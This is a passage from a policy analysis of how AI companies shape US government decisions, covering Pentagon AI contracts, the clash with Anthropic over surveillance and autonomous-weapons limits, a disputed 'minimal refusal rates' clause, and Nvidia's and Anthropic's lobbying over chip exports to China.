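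The flexibility suits AI because developers replace their models every few months, so a detailed specification could be out of date before anyone signed it. It also suits the sellers. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms, who saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its usual contracting rules and preferred agreements that were quick, negotiated and easy to change. Bowne, a US military lawyer, recommends that the Pentagon use other transactions more often.

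The exemptions have drawbacks for the government. A 1962 law requires contractors who face little competition to certify their cost and pricing data on large contracts, which helps officials spot overcharging, but other transaction agreements are exempt. Under these agreements, suppliers can also keep more of the rights to technology that the government paid them to develop, which may make later repairs slower and more expensive.

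The public also sees less of these agreements. The journalist Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that they do not appear on USASpending, the government's main spending website. Another federal database lists them, but the administration has moved it to a site where some records require a login. About half of the Pentagon's agreements go to groups of companies, and the records don't always name every member or show how the group splits the money.

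The $200 million that news reports often give as the value of OpenAI's agreement is the most the Pentagon could spend under it. The Pentagon had committed just under $2 million, or 1 per cent of that, when officials last updated the contract's entry on HigherGov, a site that collects procurement records, in March 2026. The same entry dates the award to June 2025, a month before the joint announcement. Poulson found that OpenAI had received more, $3.5 million, from a little-noticed contract to train staff at US Cyber Command. These are tiny sums for OpenAI, so it probably valued the prototype agreement mainly for the contacts and the larger sales that might follow.

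### The agreements of July 2025

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office said the four awards were meant to speed up the military's use of AI and to give the companies a better understanding of national security needs (CDAO, 2025). In its announcement, the office said little about how the companies would learn about those needs.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that the news site obtained through a lawsuit. All four agreements contain an information-sharing clause that works in both directions. The companies may receive test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return they owe the Pentagon several kinds of advice:

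| Task in the agreements | Companies | What would show that it affected strategy |
|---|---|---|
| "Inform" the Pentagon's strategy on frontier AI | All four | A dated paper whose proposals appear in a later strategy |
| Comment on plans for adopting frontier AI | All four | Versions of a plan from before and after the comments |
| Forecast the risks of coming models | All four | A new test or restriction that officials based on a forecast |
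| Join tabletop exercises, which are simulations of real situations | All four | An exercise report that led officials to change a plan |
| Brief and train staff on what models can do | All four; Google also leads seminars on responsible AI | A military use that officers first saw in a briefing |
| Explain how adversaries use AI | Google | An intelligence assessment that relies on Google's account |

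This puts a supplier in a much better position than the companies that commented on the AI Action Plan before there was a draft to read. Under the agreements, a supplier may see the Pentagon's intentions before commenting on them. It can also prepare a product for a need that its competitors haven't heard of yet.

However, the contracts and amendments record what the companies agreed to do. They don't show whether Google ever briefed anyone on foreign AI tactics, or what happened in any tabletop exercise that took place. Officials were allowed to give companies the listed information, but could have withheld most of it. The government also blacked out many passages, including the descriptions of tasks it added later, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

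Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The wording the government released supports her claim of close cooperation but is vaguer about the purpose. It mentions refining models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

The risk forecasts are the most delicate of these tasks, because the companies are describing the dangers of their own products. The contracts justify this on the grounds that frontier developers know what is coming and can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, sees a conflict of interest. She argues that the companies' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and favoured risks that suit them, such as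 an arms race. A supplier has a reason to stress threats that call for more AI and play down those that call for less. But the Pentagon should still ask the companies, since only they have seen their next models. It could deal with the conflict by having its own testers check the forecasts, but the released papers don't show whether it does.

### OpenAI's terms for classified networks

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to extend the agreements to its classified networks. Anthropic refused unless the contract set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI signed an amendment on February 27 and published extracts the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

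When OpenAI announced its first Pentagon contract in 2025, it said that every use had to be consistent with its own usage policies, as OpenAI put it then. The amendment allows "all lawful purposes". OpenAI says it kept three limits, which it calls red lines, but they are not equally strong in the published text:

| OpenAI's limit | Published contract wording | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
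| No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers | Mainly the contract, which adds "consistent with applicable laws" |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | None where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Law and Pentagon policy |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | None that need human approval under the same rules | Law and Pentagon policy |

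The second limit is the weakest, because Pentagon policy doesn't forbid autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive on them requires senior officials to check that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it allows exceptions for urgent military need. According to Toh and Ayoub, no weapon had been required to go through that review as of 2019. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. But in the extracts, only the weapons directive has a date that ties the contract to a particular version.

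OpenAI relies more on technical safeguards than on this wording. It runs the model in the cloud rather than on devices such as drones, which in its view rules out fully autonomous weapons. It also controls its safety filters and has staff with security clearances monitor how the system works. These measures hinder some uses, but a model in a data centre could still support lethal operations by helping to choose targets for a weapon elsewhere.

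OpenAI and the Pentagon added the surveillance wording in the table a few days after the signing. Critics had objected that the first version still left room for mass surveillance. Sam Altman approached Emil Michael at the Pentagon, and the two sides agreed to change the text, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI published the addition on March 2. This is fairly good evidence that a supplier can change a term, since the request, the recipient and both versions are known. But Altman was under public pressure, and the Pentagon had a reason to keep OpenAI because it had just lost its deal with Anthropic. In other circumstances, he might not have asked, or the Pentagon might not have agreed.

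OpenAI added that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use its services without a new agreement. Poulson points out that OpenAI had an active contract with Cyber Command at the time. The statement can still be accurate, because Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, but Paul Nakasone, now on OpenAI's board, used to run Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time.

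The February amendment also provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, helping government staff install and use the system. They "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region. It is not publicly known where any of them has gone. An engineer at a headquarters could report misuse to OpenAI, but could also suggest new uses to officers who would not read a policy paper.

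The amendment's "System Oversight" section is entirely blacked out. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, so it is unclear whether OpenAI negotiated more supervision than they did.

### The dispute over refusals

Another document seems to contradict OpenAI's account of its safeguards. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a version of the contract numbered P00003 called for "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as national security models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they seldom decline a request. A separate paper that both sides signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version with the same number.

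OpenAI says the document was an early draft from the Pentagon, which removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with the company. There is some reason to doubt that the document was a draft. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released papers is marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised the right one, but gave no date.

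The February 27 version has a section on mission models under the same heading, but the government blacked out its text. Releasing that text would probably settle the matter. The denials so far come from the two parties to the contract, and the clause would embarrass both.

If OpenAI's account is true, the Pentagon wanted a contract term, OpenAI objected, and the term was removed. No one else is known to have taken part. That would be a small but clear case of influence, though over OpenAI's own product and not over military policy. The removal does not show how often the delivered model refuses.

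### Eight companies on classified networks

The eight companies that accepted "lawful operational use" in May 2026 were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The deals cover networks for secret data and networks at a more highly classified level.

The announcement made the deals look more uniform than they were. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, some companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or what it would pay. OpenAI confirmed that its part was the agreement it had already made, according to an Associated Press report relayed by LB.ua's *Пентагон уклав угоди із сімома технокомпаніями для використання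 їхнього ШІ* (2026). The AP's source said the agreement requires human oversight when AI systems act autonomously or partly autonomously, and respect for constitutional rights. A supplier may be able to cite such a clause in a dispute, but most of it repeats duties that the military already has.

Congress has not seen the contracts either. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth in July that the Pentagon had given lawmakers no details beyond the phrase about lawful use. She asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, and why the Pentagon had picked Reflection, a start-up that had not yet released a model. She also asked whether officials had discussed that award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives. She gave no evidence that they had, but the question is reasonable because influence through another route can lead to a contract.

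The Pentagon presents the long list of suppliers as protection against dependence. Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", an obvious reference to Anthropic, and the press release promised a design that prevents "AI vendor lock". Michael described three kinds of supplier: companies with proprietary models, companies with open models, and companies that provide infrastructure. The open models matter because a customer can inspect and modify them, as TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* explains, and can usually keep running them if the developer stops supplying them.

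The eight companies offer fewer than eight independent alternatives. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide the computing on which other companies' models run, so a dispute with one of them could interrupt several models at once. Nvidia is an investor in Reflection. An agency that wanted to replace a frontier model in May had three realistic options, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, and could use Nvidia's open models for some tasks.

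### Does the supplier's advice change strategy?

A contract can affect strategy in three ways. The supplier gives advice, its product comes with default settings that users tend not to change, and replacing the product may cost so much that the customer gives in on other matters. The public evidence for these three effects varies in quality.

The agreements show that the four companies had access to the Pentagon and were invited to advise it. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, published in January 2026, six months after the companies took on a duty to inform its thinking, allows a simple test of their influence. The strategy strongly favors commercial models, which would suit all four, but the AI office had already announced a "commercial-first" approach when it signed the agreements. On limits to military use, the department moved away from its advisers. Toh and Ayoub quote its demand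 to be free of usage policies that might restrict lawful applications, while OpenAI had said in 2025 that its own policies would apply and Anthropic insisted on its limits to the end. If either company used its advisory role to argue for supplier limits, it did not persuade the department.

Officials may rely more on a supplier's advice when they lack the staff to answer a question themselves. A 2022 review by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, found that the department did not have the people or tools to check whether suppliers followed its principles on responsible AI. It depended on suppliers to monitor themselves, and some left out basic facts about how their algorithms worked. Toh and Ayoub also report that the Pentagon relied on Scale AI, which sells it language models, to develop a framework for testing such models. Scale's work probably affected what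 the Pentagon measures, but finding out whether the framework favoured the company would require comparing it with an independent proposal.

### Technical defaults

A default is what a product does unless someone changes it. OpenAI's defaults include its decision to stay in the cloud and the point at which its filters stop an answer. OpenAI says it has full discretion over these filters and can update them. In principle, an analyst could find that the model no longer answers a question it answered the day before, even though no official had changed a rule and the contract was the same.

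The Army has had a related problem with a battlefield communications system that Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others developed. In September 2025 an internal memo warned of "critical deficiencies". The Army could not control what users could see or do, because it could not look inside the system. For a time, the suppliers' design determined a matter of military security that commanders should have decided. The Army says it fixed the faults immediately, which suggests that a determined customer can change a supplier's defaults once it notices them.

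The government takes seriously the possibility that a model's defaults could change a strategy, though none of this shows that one has. If the disputed draft is genuine, the Pentagon tried to buy a different default on refusals. NSPM-11's rule against suppliers blocking or degrading military systems has a similar aim. Less visible defaults are harder to guard against. Without refusing anything, a model could list the same option first every time a planner asks for five, and officers may follow such a list out of habit.

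### The cost of switching

To replace a model on a classified network, officials have to license the new one, approve its security and connect it to the data. Someone must also check that the old instructions still produce sensible results. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, started in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. By May 2026 more than 1.3 million people had used it, and they had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with a model's help. Each agent that people rely on would need testing with a new model.

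The war in Iran provided the best evidence so far that the Pentagon finds it hard to stop using an AI supplier's product. Anthropic's Claude had been the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified network, according to the Washington Examiner, and the military used it with Palantir's Maven system to sift intelligence and suggest hundreds of targets. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that Central Command kept using Claude in the bombing campaign after Secretary Hegseth had banned the company.

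Yet this dependence did not get Anthropic the terms it wanted. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI within days, and two months later it had eight suppliers on its list. The difficulty of switching seems to have given Anthropic some time and little else. It might protect a supplier better in a dispute over price or a missed deadline, which the customer would care less about winning.

Older contracts suggest that dependence grows as a system spreads. Toh and Ayoub point out that the Pentagon left maintenance of the F-35 fighter to its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, early in the programme, and has struggled to oversee repairs and control costs ever since. They also note that the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on Maven through 2029, almost three times the original budget. The increase could just mean that the software is useful. But Maven now connects many data sources and several commands,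 so Palantir would be far harder to replace than a company whose model answers questions through Maven. The Army did change suppliers for its augmented-reality headsets, though. By 2023 it had spent about $1.5 billion on headsets that made most of the soldiers in a test feel unwell, and in 2025 it gave Microsoft's contract, worth up to $22 billion, to Anduril.

The Pentagon knows the danger, and in August 2025 it issued guidance on securing the intellectual property rights it needs to maintain, repair and upgrade AI systems, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. Whether it gets those rights depends on each negotiation. The Pentagon also prefers other transaction agreements, which work against the guidance by giving suppliers more room to keep their rights.

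### The case that the buyer is in charge

Many people who know defence purchasing would say that this worry is mistaken. The Pentagon asked for the advice, wrote it into the agreements and remains free to ignore it. Commercial firms, not government laboratories, now lead the development of AI, so a military that refused to learn from them would plan around outdated technology. Bowne argues that the department has to be an attractive customer, since most of these firms can earn enough elsewhere. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown's CSET, told the Washington Examiner that the classified-network deals were "a necessity" and long overdue.

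The record supports much of this argument. The Pentagon got nearly the same wording from eight companies on permitted uses, the most contested term. The outcomes of OpenAI's other requests in February also fit the argument. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. The May agreements appear to grant that request, but the Pentagon already wanted every company to allow lawful use. OpenAI also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, but the Pentagon designated it one in March. OpenAI asked at a very favorable time, since it had just agreed to supply the classified networks.

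The Pentagon can insist on being allowed to use a model for any lawful purpose, but it may still depend on the supplier to tell it how reliable the model is, which dangers to test for and what the next version will do. Hegseth has also halved the staff of the office that oversees the testing of major weapons, which leaves the department less able to check what suppliers say. Suppliers are therefore more likely to influence how the military uses AI than which uses are allowed.

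Better evidence on both points may already exist. Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of the eight agreements and every change proposed during the negotiations. With those documents, a reader could see which terms the Pentagon imposed and which a supplier wrote.

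## Chip exports to China: opposing companies, different routes

Nvidia wants to sell advanced AI chips to China, and Anthropic wants the United States to forbid it. Both companies have pressed the Trump administration since early 2025. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went mainly to Trump and his advisers. Anthropic argued in essays and written submissions. Members of Congress who wanted tighter controls tried to write them into law.

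### What the chips do and how a licence works

Developers use Nvidia's data-centre chips both to train AI models and to run them. The United States began restricting sales of the best ones to China in 2022, mainly because it feared they would help the Chinese military. The early limits mostly capped calculation speed. Nvidia then designed a chip for China, the H20, that calculates slowly enough to stay under the limits but has fast memory. Fast memory helps most when a finished model is writing long answers, so the H20 is more useful than its calculation speed suggests. The H200, which Nvidia also sells to American customers, calculates more than six times as fast as the H20. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips are better still.

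A company that wants to export a controlled chip applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that Jeffrey Kessler runs. The bureau consults other departments and considers the product, the buyer and the likely use. It refuses by default when an application falls under a "presumption of denial", but has no default answer under "case-by-case review". Even if the bureau grants a licence for the chips, the buyer's government can block their import.

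### From the H20 restriction to the H200 licences

In early April 2025, Huang attended a dinner at Trump's club in Florida where a seat reportedly cost $1 million. NPR reported on April 9 that, after the dinner, the White House had dropped a plan to restrict the H20. That same day, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and on April 14 it said the rule would last indefinitely. Officials said the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to a company filing quoted by TipRanks (2025). Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and orders, and it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter.

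Huang met Trump again in July, and Nvidia then said officials had assured it of H20 licences. "I don't think I changed his mind," Huang told reporters in Beijing, according to The Independent's *Nvidia CEO downplays role in lifting US ban on chip sales*. He said the decision had been up to the two governments and their trade talks.

In August Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent of the H20 revenue and that Huang had talked him down to 15. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15 per cent but had published no regulation requiring it. The company also warned investors that such a demand could lead to lawsuits. In a later filing, Nvidia (2026) described the expectation as "15% or more".

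Trump announced late on December 8, 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 and that the government would take 25 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) gives the date as December 9, the date in India at the time. It also describes an agreement with Xi Jinping, but Trump wrote in his post only that he had informed Xi, who had "responded positively".

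The Bureau of Industry and Security followed with a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which came out on January 13 and took effect two days later. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. The seller has to show that American customers have enough chips and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips going to China. Shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

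The law firm Covington (2026) noted that H200s sent to China from any country other than the United States still face a presumption of denial. Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States first, where the government collects its 25 per cent as an import tariff. Charging it on import avoids the Constitution's ban on taxing exports.

These permissions produced much smaller sales than the headlines suggested:

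| Period | What Washington allowed | What Nvidia sold |
|---|---|---|
| From August 2025 | H20 sales under licence | About $60 million of H20s |
| February to April 2026 | Small amounts of H200s | No H200 revenue |
| May to mid-July 2026 | H200 sales to ten Chinese companies | "Minimal" H200 exports, according to Kessler |
| Late July to October 25, 2026 | The same | $2.4 billion of H200s and other chips of that generation |
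| From November 17, 2026 | Licences still possible | No further shipments planned |

The H20 figure comes from Nvidia's annual report, and Kessler's remark from AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Commerce Department approved 879,868 advanced chips, including some from AMD, for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records released by a House committee chairman and reported in Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026).

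Beijing caused much of the gap because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing let in the first H200s only in August, under its own import licences. In November about 600,000 H200s were still waiting in Hong Kong. The $2.4 billion was only about 2 per cent of Nvidia's forecast revenue for the quarter.

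### Huang's route: Trump, Sacks and the Commerce Department

Huang gave Trump's advisers much the same argument he gave reporters, that if Chinese developers can't buy American chips, they will buy from Huawei, which will use the money to catch up. In May 2025 he called the controls a "failure" (Stewart and Eadicicco, 2025, *Nvidia will stop including China in its forecasts*). That July, The New York Times reported that Huang had found an ally in David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, who made a similar case inside the White House.

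Nvidia also asked to sell Blackwell chips to China, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Marco Rubio and other senior officials had persuaded Trump not to discuss Blackwell sales with Xi at their October meeting. If so, officials with regular access to the president blocked a request from a chief executive he liked.

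Nvidia also dealt with the officials who carry out the policy. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, but he may have been following Trump's policy without prompting from Nvidia. A more troubling report concerns Megaspeed, a large buyer of Nvidia's chips in Singapore. The New York Times found that the Commerce Department had halted an investigation of Megaspeed and passed it to the Justice Department after Nvidia's representatives contacted Commerce officials, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). It is not publicly known what the representatives asked for. The transfer may not have been a favour, since the Justice Department can bring criminal charges.

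Huang's friendship with Trump was most visible in November 2026. Huang resigned on November 12 after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of working with Chinese intelligence. Trump called for his return, and the board reinstated him on November 23. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). In this case the president influenced the company, and his support for Huang did not bring looser rules. On November 16, while Huang was out of office, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad (The Indian Express, *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*). Huang's absence may have made the restrictions easier to impose, but the scandal would have made it hard to do nothing.

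### Anthropic's public campaign

Anthropic made its case mostly in public. In January 2025, Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a security adviser from Trump's first term, urged Trump in the Wall Street Journal to keep and tighten the controls. In March, in its submission for the AI Action Plan, Anthropic asked the government to restrict the H20 in particular. In April, it wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed others alongside live lobsters. Nvidia called these "tall tales". On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

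The government restricted the H20 about a month after Anthropic's submission, but no public document shows that an official relied on the company's letter. Members of Congress from both parties had already asked for the same restriction in January and February. A research group had also argued that Tencent, a Chinese internet company, was probably already breaking the rules by training a large model on H20s, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

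Anthropic had no comparable success afterwards. When the H200 rule came out, Amodei compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison got a lot of attention at the World Economic Forum in Davos, but the rule stayed in force.

Anthropic has commercial as well as security reasons for its position. Chinese developers compete with it at much lower prices, and having fewer chips would slow them down. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, but Anthropic continued to oppose it on exports.

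### The GAIN AI Act and the companies that took sides

Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act in 2025 to give American customers first claim on advanced chips before a company could sell them to China. That appealed to cloud companies, which could not get enough of them. The Wall Street Journal reported that November on which companies supported the bill:

| Company | Position on the GAIN AI Act | Commercial interest |
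|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Against | Sells the chips |
| Anthropic | For | Needs chips and competes with Chinese developers |
| Microsoft | For, publicly | Buys chips for its cloud |
| Amazon | For, in private talks with Senate staff | Buys Nvidia's chips and also designs its own |
| OpenAI | No known position | Needs chips, and Nvidia is an investor |
| Meta | No known position | Buys chips for its own models |

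Sam Altman of OpenAI had said in August that his instinct was that export controls don't work, but he was speaking about the policy in general, not Banks's bill.

The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the defence authorization act in October 2025. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that Nvidia then led a lobbying effort against the bill, with White House support, and that the final text left it out. Huang went to the Capitol on December 3, the day he discussed export controls with Trump, and called the bill detrimental to the United States. Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it, but the spending figure can't be confirmed from Nvidia's lobbying reports.

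Nvidia's opponents soon tried again. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. That version would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences by joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The president could veto such a resolution, which weakens the power. The version now before Congress would instead stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Two other bills accompany it: the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track exported chips, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines.

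Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers were already moving all three bills into the defence bill in July. So Huang's scandal did not start the effort, although it probably helped. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed from negotiators on December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing at which Huang testified. Both chambers still have to pass the final text.

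Anthropic lobbied on the AI OVERWATCH Act, but a 42–2 vote suggests that most members needed little persuading. Nvidia's own conduct may have mattered more. Onmanorama's *Colette Kress, CFO who challenged Jensen Huang’s bets, named Nvidia interim CEO* (2026) reports that a person familiar with Nvidia told Reuters the company had picked "a fight over export controls" under Huang, while other technology firms try to make friends in Washington.

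The main argument against the bills draws on an earlier defence act. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to treat American communications satellites as munitions. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But Washington was approving H200 sales during that period and Beijing was holding them up, so American controls can't be the whole reason for Huawei's growth.

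### Which company changed which decision

The five questions give different answers for different parts of this dispute:

| Decision | Who had asked for it | Who else wanted it | What would probably have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 restricted, April 2025 | Anthropic | Members of both parties, outside researchers | The same |
| H20 allowed, July 2025 | Nvidia | Sacks, China's government | Perhaps the same, as part of a trade deal |
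| 15 per cent instead of 20, August 2025 | Nvidia | AMD, which got the same terms | 20 per cent |
| GAIN AI Act dropped, December 2025 | Nvidia | The White House | Uncertain |
| H200 allowed, December 2025 | Nvidia | Sacks | No sale, or a weaker chip |
| Blackwell refused | Anthropic | Rubio, much of Congress | The same |

In the clearest case of influence, Huang asked for a lower percentage and got it, according to Trump. It was also one of the smallest cases, since the H20 licences brought in only $60 million and the five-point reduction therefore saved Nvidia about $3 million.

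The H200 decision is much more important and harder to explain. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that the decision followed both the summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Huang, so it is unclear which of them persuaded Trump.

**Trade talks** explain the H20 reversal fairly well. Washington needed rare-earth magnets from China that summer, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the chips had been part of the deal. Huang may also have had some influence, because the White House economist Kevin Hassett had said in June that "very, very high-end Nvidia" chips would stay restricted, though it is unclear whether he meant the H20. Trade explains the H200 decision less well. Trump announced it more than five weeks after he met Xi, and China then discouraged its companies from buying the chip, which would be unusual if it had bargained for it.

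**Trump's own views.** Trump likes deals in which the government gets a share, and he has repeatedly opposed selling Blackwell chips to China. Allowing an older chip for a 25 per cent cut fits both preferences. But his administration restricted the much weaker H20 in April 2025, so either his view changed or he had not yet formed one. Huang was talking to him during that time and may have helped shape what later seemed to be Trump's own view.

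Huang argues that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", and Sacks held a similar view. If Sacks wrote a memo on the subject before he first discussed exports with Huang, it would show whether he reached that view independently. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that by January 2026 Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200. The Commerce Department issued the rule anyway, which suggests that the policy no longer depended on the belief in dependence alone.

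Nvidia's size helps explain why Huang gets meetings. Nvidia is the world's most valuable company, and a fall in its shares hurts millions of investors. Trump is one of them, according to Khaama Press' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention*. But size doesn't explain why the same company lost in April 2025, won in July and never got permission to sell Blackwell chips. Microsoft and Amazon are also very large, and they were on the losing side over the GAIN AI Act.

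Huang probably did influence the H200 decision. He asked for permission to sell better chips, met Trump five days before the announcement, and won approval for a much stronger chip than the one allowed after the trade talks. Security officials had just defeated his larger request, so the H200 looks like a compromise between them and Nvidia. Without Huang, Trump might have left the H20 as the limit. It is harder to credit Nvidia alone with getting the GAIN AI Act dropped, because the White House was about to allow H200 sales and had its own reason to oppose a law that could interfere with them.

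Better evidence may come out soon. Scott told Huang he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records and correspondence on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott's committee has also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. Lutnick could say who first proposed the H200.

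### How far this applies to AI developers

Nvidia publishes some AI models, but its main business is selling chips to the companies that train the leading ones. Chips gave Huang something to offer Trump that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly lack. The government can include a chip shipment in a trade deal, tax it at the border, or allow an older product while holding back the newest. A developer's request for a testing rule, or for no rule, is harder to grant in part.

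AI developers may avoid opposing Nvidia because they need its chips, which are in short supply, and because Nvidia invests in several of them. This may explain OpenAI's silence on the GAIN AI Act, though OpenAI may simply not have cared much about the bill. Amazon preferred to talk to Senate staff in private, as one would expect from an Nvidia customer. A count of public positions would therefore probably understate support for the bill among Nvidia's customers.

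Since June 2026, when the government used export controls against Anthropic's Fable, model developers have had to deal with the same bureau that licenses Nvidia's chips. They have good reason to do as Huang did and go to the president, who can overrule the bureau. Even so, when Trump permitted the H200 sales, he could not make China accept the chips or keep Congress from returning to the subject a year later.

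## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a supplier tries to set limits

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon told the company to drop every restriction in its usage policy and make the model available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two that banned mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The dispute that followed is the best test so far of whether a company can set military policy through contract terms.

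### The demand and the strategy memorandum

In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. Both limits had been in Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon from the start. The same terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon had accepted these terms and had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after an 18-month review. The Pentagon therefore wanted a change, and Anthropic only had to keep a clause it already had.

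On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that required officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. The requirement appeared in a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The Pentagon had made the same demand of Anthropic months earlier, but the memorandum made a compromise harder because an exception for Anthropic would now have broken a published rule. Anthropic's refusal may have prompted the rule, though no public document shows why Hegseth added the section. If the refusal did prompt it, the company changed the strategy in the opposite direction from the one it wanted.

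Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged draft wording by email from December to early March. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If the company refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Lin later pointed out that the two threats were inconsistent, because one treated the company as a danger and the other as essential. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

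### Who should decide

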